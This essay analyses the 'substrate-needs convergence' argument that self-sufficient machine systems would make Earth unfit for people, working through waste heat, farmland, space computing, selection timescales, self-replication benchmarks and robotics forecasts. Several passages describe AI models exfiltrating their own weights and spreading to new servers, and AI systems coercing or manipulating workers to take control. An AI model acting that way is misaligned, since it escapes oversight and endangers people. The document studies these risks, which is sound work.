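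On those assumptions, perfectly black panels would have to cover about 34 per cent of the Earth's surface to warm it by 10 K, but land makes up only 29 per cent. A machine system that ran on sunlight would therefore run out of land before it overheated the planet, and people would run out of food even earlier.

Assume that solar farms produce an average of 10 watts of electricity per square metre of ground, a reasonable figure for real ones. Covering the world's 16 million square kilometres of cropland with them would then supply about 160 TW, only eight times what people use now. This land use is more worrying than the waste heat, because a system could grow to that size long before it noticeably warmed the planet.

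A planner who wanted to protect food production could put solar panels in deserts first, and the Sahara alone would supply about 90 TW at the same output per unit area. Unplanned growth would be less likely to spare farmland. Solar developers already like farmland because it is flat, sunny and close to power lines, and landowners and planning laws restrain them. Neither would restrain a self-sufficient machine system that was indifferent to people.

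### Leaving the Earth

Balbi and Lingam describe three paths for a civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. It can keep growing until it dies out, stop growing, or move industry into space, where it can shed heat over a much larger area. Space suits machines better than people, which is why Porter thought machines might leave the Earth alone.

Companies have started to put computers in orbit. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centres, and later trained a small language model on it. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

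These projects are evidence that hardware can run far from anything people need, and that some companies expect this to be worthwhile. Cooling is difficult despite the cold of space, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Radiating one megawatt at room temperature takes about 1,200 square metres of radiator. More importantly, people on Earth made all the chips, panels and rockets. The projects move the running of hardware into space but leave its manufacture on the ground, and for now they add to the industry there.

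Machines on Earth might keep growing in number even if machines could build everything in space. More than 50 million people left Europe between 1820 and 1930, and Europe's population still more than doubled. Ellen made the same point with the example of an invasive species.

Access to space does make it much easier for machines to leave the Earth alone, but only if something is directing their growth. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a system that could use the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth.

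Growth would eventually have to slow in space too. If energy use equalled all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and then grew by 2 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's entire output after about 1,100 years.

### Where growth would stop

Petillo asks sceptics to explain why machines would leave any part of the living world alone. A more useful question is whether the machines would stop growing before or after they had made the planet unfit for people, since no growth can continue indefinitely on one planet.

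Machines have some reasons to stop heating the planet, because heat makes computers harder to cool and chip factories could not run on a planet that had lost its water. But these reasons would take effect only after the planet had become very dangerous for people. At 10 or 12 K of warming, a data centre would need better cooling, while people in large parts of the tropics could no longer work outside or, on the worst days, survive there.

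Slower growth would only delay the warming. At 0.1 per cent a year, energy use would take about 6,800 years to reach the level that causes 10 K of warming. Balbi and Lingam note that any growth that continues eventually crosses the same thresholds. They also mention ways of raising the thresholds, such as reflecting sunlight into space. Offsetting 10 K of warming from waste heat would require reflecting about 15 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, and crops would have to grow in dimmer light.

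Most of these thresholds also fall short of the human extinction that the proponents claim. Heat that made large areas uninhabitable would be a catastrophe, but other areas would remain habitable. About 50 million years ago the Earth was some 10 to 15 K warmer than it was before industry, and mammals, including early primates, lived as far north as Wyoming. They had far longer to adapt, and machinery did not cover their forests. Still, heat by itself would probably not kill everyone until warming approached the 42 K at which the planet starts to lose its water. For extinction to happen sooner, the proponents need the loss of farmland, water or some less obvious condition to cause it, and they have not shown that machines would keep expanding into places where little sunlight, ore or water was left.

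### Sharing a body or a chemistry

Evolution has sometimes turned a competitor into a partner. Well over a billion years ago, one single-celled organism took in another without digesting it, and the descendants of the second are the mitochondria that supply energy in our cells. Porter thought a similar symbiosis between machines and living things was conceivable. Ellen replied that we can infer little from earlier partnerships between organisms about one between organisms and machines, because the machines' economy would separate from ours.

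Mitochondria and their host cells remain partners because neither can live without the other and because they are passed on together when the cell divides. A self-sufficient machine system by definition does not need people, so it would lack both ties. These ties could form earlier, while machines still depend on human workers, but the system would have to become self-sufficient without breaking them. Hendrycks expects competition to produce systems that get around any such dependence.

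Surviving as a partner might also be less attractive than it sounds. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, though their free-living ancestors probably had thousands.

A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* suggested that an AI which foresaw the conflict could avoid it by copying itself onto a different substrate, such as biological computers. Yen considers a simpler version, in which the machines' chips are made of carbon, and accepts that this would make poisoning less likely. But Yen argues that the machines might still reduce the supply of oxygen and water, and would compete with people for materials. Even chimpanzees, whose bodies need almost exactly what ours do, lost the competition for resources to people.

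The chimpanzee example weakens Yen's case. If people can drive an animal with nearly the same needs towards extinction, the harm requires only a more capable competitor for the same land, not a different substrate. The example is also hard to reconcile with the proponents' answer to Petillo that substrate-needs convergence would apply little, or not at all, to bioengineered workers. Such workers would be less likely to poison the air, but they could still take the farmland.

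### Would the same argument doom people without AI?

Waste heat would rise with energy use in the same way whether people or machines ran the factories. If human energy use kept growing at 2 per cent a year, people would overheat the planet in about 340 years. An argument based only on growth would therefore also prove that human industry must destroy human life, and most people would take that as a reason to doubt the argument.

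Proponents reply that people, unlike machines, depend on the living world. In a comment under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo describes how people learn restraint from that dependence. A useful technology soon becomes compulsory, because anyone who does without it falls behind. It then changes people's habits and values, sometimes with results that even its inventors dislike. Societies that have suffered from this learn to plan more carefully, or keep protective customs even after everyone has forgotten the reasons for them.

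Heat shows a real difference between people and machines. People suffer at 2 or 3 K of warming, well before the planet becomes unliveable, and that suffering gives them a reason to act. Machines that tolerated much more warming would not get this warning from their own condition.

But dependence does not guarantee restraint. People have known for decades that greenhouse gases endanger them and have kept releasing them. People can also show restraint without dependence, as when governments protect whales and pandas that few people need for survival. About two-thirds of people now live in countries where women have, on average, too few children to replace the population. Couples there are not limiting their families to save the planet. Selection should favour people who have more children, yet birth rates have stayed low for decades. Selection may eventually reverse this, but people can want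 something other than growth for many generations.

The reply therefore explains why machines would lack one source of restraint that people have, but it does not rule out a designer supplying another. A machine restrained this way would still have its own parts working normally in conditions that harmed people, so it would have to rely entirely on measurements of people and their surroundings, and on keeping the instruction to respond to them.

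## How long it would take, and how close machines are to self-sufficiency

A safeguard that has to hold for a century is much easier to build than one that has to hold for a million years. Landry thinks any safeguard would fail within a few centuries. According to Ellen in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Landry estimates that selection among the parts of a self-sufficient machine system would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. By comparison, life on Earth took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that is causing a mass extinction.

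Ellen gives four reasons for expecting machines to be so much faster. They would start with working functions copied from human data and infrastructure, whereas the first living things started from scratch. Standard hardware runs the same code everywhere, so a useful change can spread without moving much matter. Machines could also reproduce their hardware in days to months, while people take decades to reproduce. Finally, Ellen sees a terraforming gap between the present Earth and the conditions machines need.

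The first three are good reasons to expect machines to change faster than organisms did, but they don't show how much faster. A process a thousand times as fast would still take 3.7 million years, and Landry's figure of 500 years requires one more than seven million times as fast. Landry does not appear to have published a calculation behind that figure. The terraforming gap is a weaker reason, because a larger gap takes longer to close at any given speed.

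### How fast one variant could spread

Population geneticists have a standard approximation for how long a variant takes to go from a single copy to nearly the whole population. If it leaves a fraction *s* more copies than its rivals in each generation, and the population has *N* members, the number of generations is about

t ≈ (2/s) ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. Yudkowsky's figure of 768 generations for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage comes from this formula, with a population of 100,000.

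In a machine system with a million controllers of one kind, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would need about 2,760 generations to take over. That is 230 years if the system replaces its controllers every month and 2,760 years if it replaces them every year, so Landry's estimate lies within this range. The table shows how the time changes with the size of the advantage and the share of the variant's copies that the system finds and removes each generation.

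| Advantage | Copies removed | Generations | Monthly replacement | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 276 | 23 years | 276 years |
| 1% | None | 2,760 | 230 years | 2,760 years |
| 0.1% | None | 27,600 | 2,300 years | 27,600 years |
| 1% | 0.5% | 5,580 | 465 years | 5,580 years |
| 1% | 0.9% | 30,400 | 2,530 years | 30,400 years |
| 1% | 1% | Never | Never | Never |

The size of the population matters much less. A trillion controllers instead of a million would only double the time.

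To take over within 500 years, a variant would need an advantage of about 0.5 per cent with monthly replacement, or 5.5 per cent with yearly replacement. Ellen's "days to months" is the time machines would need to make a part, but in a system of constant size the length of a generation depends on how long parts stay in service. Data centres often keep servers for five or six years, and solar panels can last 25 years or more. With five-year generations, Landry's 500 years would hold only 100, and the variant would need an advantage of roughly 30 per cent.

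Software can spread much faster. If a program could copy itself once a minute, 2,760 generations would take less than two days. But the variants that most concern Ellen spread through their effects on the world, which take time. In the smelter example, the hot-running software spreads only after its smelters have produced extra parts and the system has built new smelters from them. A generation lasts as long as that cycle, however quickly the code can be copied.

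The formula leaves out two other delays. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving its first generations, so about 50 such variants would have to arise before one took hold. The variant's effects on air, water or farmland would then need time to build up. But many variants could spread at once, and some might have much larger advantages.

A commenter under Ellen's post argued that engineering visibly works much faster than selection. Ellen asked the commenter to consider how comprehensive a design is as well as how quickly engineers can produce it. The calculation partly supports the commenter. With monthly replacement and a 1 per cent advantage, a variant starting at one part in a million would take 77 years to reach one part in a hundred, and another 38 to reach half. A machine that monitored the right conditions would therefore have decades to respond.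 Ellen's point is that speed would not help a machine that monitored the wrong conditions.

### Eventually, and slowly enough

A commenter who suspected that the proofs assume infinite time asked whether the process would finish before the heat death of the universe. Petillo replied that the timescales are short enough to matter. However, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives no date for extinction, which happens "eventually" in step 9, and the introduction to *Substrate Needs Convergence* refers only to "the long term".

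Predicting when extinction would happen requires an estimate of the rate of irreversible failure. If the chance of such a failure is the same in every century, it must be about 13 per cent per century for extinction within 500 years to be 50 per cent likely, and about 45 per cent for it to be 95 per cent likely. Showing that this chance is above zero is enough to conclude that extinction will happen eventually, but not to estimate how likely it is within 500 years, or even 500 million.

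The reader who raised the information-theory objection thought convergence might well be inevitable eventually, but that people might accept it if the expected time was long enough or the chance in any given period low enough. The project participant agreed, and wanted somebody to investigate whether slowing the process could amount to solving the problem. The reader had also suggested that faster processes inside an AI system might drown out selection. The participant thought this would probably be true for a while but doubted it would last.

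One benchmark for whether failure would be slow enough is how long a typical mammal species lasts, which is about a million years. If the chance of an irreversible failure were one in 10,000 per century, the average wait would also be about a million years, so the machines would add a risk about as large as the natural extinction risk other mammals have faced. The safeguards need not last forever, because the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for people within about a billion years.

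Longer-lasting parts would slow selection in direct proportion. If controllers lasted 25 years, the variant with a 1 per cent advantage would need about 69,000 years to take over. Repair, by contrast, can stop a variant completely. In the table, removing 0.9 per cent of the variant's copies gives a delay of 2,530 years with monthly replacement, and removing 1 per cent stops it. A designer who can get that close can usually stop the variant, so repair is unlikely to work for a million years and then fail. This holds only for variants the system can recognise. The reader conceded that one might expect the self-copying parts to win this kind of arms race, because they have to succeed only once.

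Even 500 years might be long enough for an aligned AI that planned to shut itself down. Dakara proposed one in a comment under *The convergent dynamic we missed*, suggesting that it could first document the danger of building such systems and train people to reason better. Ellen objected to staking all life on the hope that an AI which emerged from corporate competition would understand the argument and act on it coherently. Ellen's objection is a reason to doubt that companies will build such an AI, but it doesn't make the AI impossible.

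### Software that copies itself

These timescales all begin only once a self-sufficient machine system exists. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) counts AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even after every human suddenly died. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

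The easiest part of the test is copying software. In 2025, Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover what a program would need to do to spread without help, such as getting money and computing power, stealing a copy of its own model, installing it on another computer and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine when only the hardest version of each task was used. It could rent servers and write programs that spread, but it struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

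The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, found that two newer models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on its self-replication tests, compared with about 5 per cent for models in 2023. The institute still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. These tests concern the "feral" AI that Boudry and the evolutionary biologists disagree about. Such AI would still depend on people for its hardware.

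AI is also taking over some of the work of developing AI. To judge how far this has gone, Cotra asks in a later Planned Obsolescence post how much an industry's output would fall if all the people left. For farming the answer has always been 100 per cent, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" when machines can first produce anything by themselves, however badly. Cotra thinks AI research has probably not reached adequacy, and that a team of only AI agents would get stuck within weeks, though she would not be shocked to learn otherwise. She expects AI research to reach it within a couple of years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a related milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. During 2026 the group's Daniel Kokotajlo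 moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Even if machines did all AI research, they would still depend on people for chips and electricity. To be self-sufficient, they would have to run what Cotra calls AI production without people, including power plants, chip factories and the companies that equip them. She expects this to come after automated AI research, once AI systems can learn physical skills from much less data than they need today.

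### Robots, mines and chip factories

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, give very different forecasts. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

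Some factories already run almost by themselves. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots for more than 20 years, sometimes for weeks without anyone on the factory floor. But people repair the machines, and people elsewhere supply the metal, motors and chips. The world has more than four million industrial robots, mostly arms fixed in place that repeat a few movements.

To take over the remaining jobs, robots would have to be more flexible. Manufacturers make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but Cotra and Lee agree that these are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can grip an egg without breaking it. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype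 robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

Lee bases his caution on sidewalk delivery robots. When he visited Starship, a company that makes them, six years earlier, its robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not a common sight. He cannot say exactly why, though he suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits all played a part. Once somebody builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of affordable ones. Cotra replies that steady growth in production can be extrapolated once it has begun, as it was for solar panels and batteries. They mainly disagree about whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of that trend.

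Chip factories are a further obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories going again, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan have unwritten knowledge of particular machines. The supply chain is also long. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits, buys from about 5,000 suppliers. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this unwritten knowledge, since demand for AI chips exceeds what factories can make, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is stronger for the chip factories than for the thousands of small suppliers, where automation would bring in much less money. She expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, so her forecast depends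 on them.

Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee expects companies to keep automating 95 to 99 per cent of a job and paying someone to do the rest, because a simple robot with a human helper is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. The remaining work is also spread around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there.

### How quickly automated industry could grow

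Once machines could do all the work, their numbers could grow quickly. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, that robots and the factories that make them could double about once a year if AI did all the thinking and physical technology stayed at today's level. They expect nanotechnology to eventually shorten the doubling time to days or weeks. For comparison, China's economy doubled about every seven years during its fastest decades.

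A rough calculation gives a longer doubling time. The world's buildings, machines and infrastructure are worth perhaps three and a half years of its output. If an automated economy reinvested everything it produced, and 5 per cent of its equipment wore out each year, it would double in about three years. Cheap robots working around the clock would get more output from the same equipment, which could bring the time closer to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate.

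Growth this fast would leave selection little time to act. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would become dangerous across much of the planet in only about ten years. If each doubling is one generation, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would increase its share in that time from one part in a million to 1.1 parts in a million. To reach half the population in the same ten years, it would have to leave about four times as many copies as its rivals in every generation. Whoever or whatever set the industry's growth rate would therefore determine whether people survived, long before small differences between parts mattered much. Substrate-needs convergence would become the main danger only if the system had already limited its own growth and kept within that limit for centuries.

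Cotra imagines that AI might eventually run on microscopic, bacteria-like devices that could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. At six hours a generation, 2,760 generations would take less than two years, so Landry's estimate would be far too long. But machines made of these elements would also be more like living things than the silicon hardware the argument mostly relies on.

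### A system that still needs people

Until machines can maintain and replace themselves, killing everyone would also destroy the machines. Cotra argues that a hostile AI would therefore have to become self-sufficient before it could do so safely. The same limit applies to unplanned harm, since a variant that poisoned the technicians who made its spare parts would soon run out of parts. Petillo argues that people's dependence on nature restrains them, and by the same reasoning dependence on people should restrain machines.

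AI's dependence on people gives humanity only limited protection. If Cotra's guess is right, AI depends on tens of millions of people, less than 1 per cent of humanity, and harming the rest would not necessarily affect its supply of parts. Dependence is also a poor safeguard against slow damage, because a variant that ruins the soil over 50 years can spread for decades before anyone goes hungry.

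Machines that still depend on people could nevertheless take control. Cotra thinks AI systems could rule the world while people continued to do essential physical work, and could manipulate or coerce some of them into building whatever the systems still lacked. Lee can imagine AI running a whole society by giving instructions through earpieces to workers who wear cameras, a decade or more before robots could do those workers' jobs. He hopes that people would refuse. If machines came to need only a few thousand workers instead of millions, a small group of willing or frightened helpers would be enough.

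People's strongest protection during this period is that they are still part of how machines reproduce. They can refuse to mine the ore, make a part or switch on a new factory, which gives them much the same power over machines that breeders have over dogs. Cotra notes that AI could become capable of self-sufficiency before anyone deployed it widely enough to achieve it, for instance if people still built and maintained the power plants. She expects companies to hand over those jobs as soon as they can, because machines would do them faster and more cheaply.

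Companies could give up this power without noticing. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots do most of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the system could run without the few people still involved. She wants researchers to map everything AI production requires and track how many people could disappear without the machines stopping.
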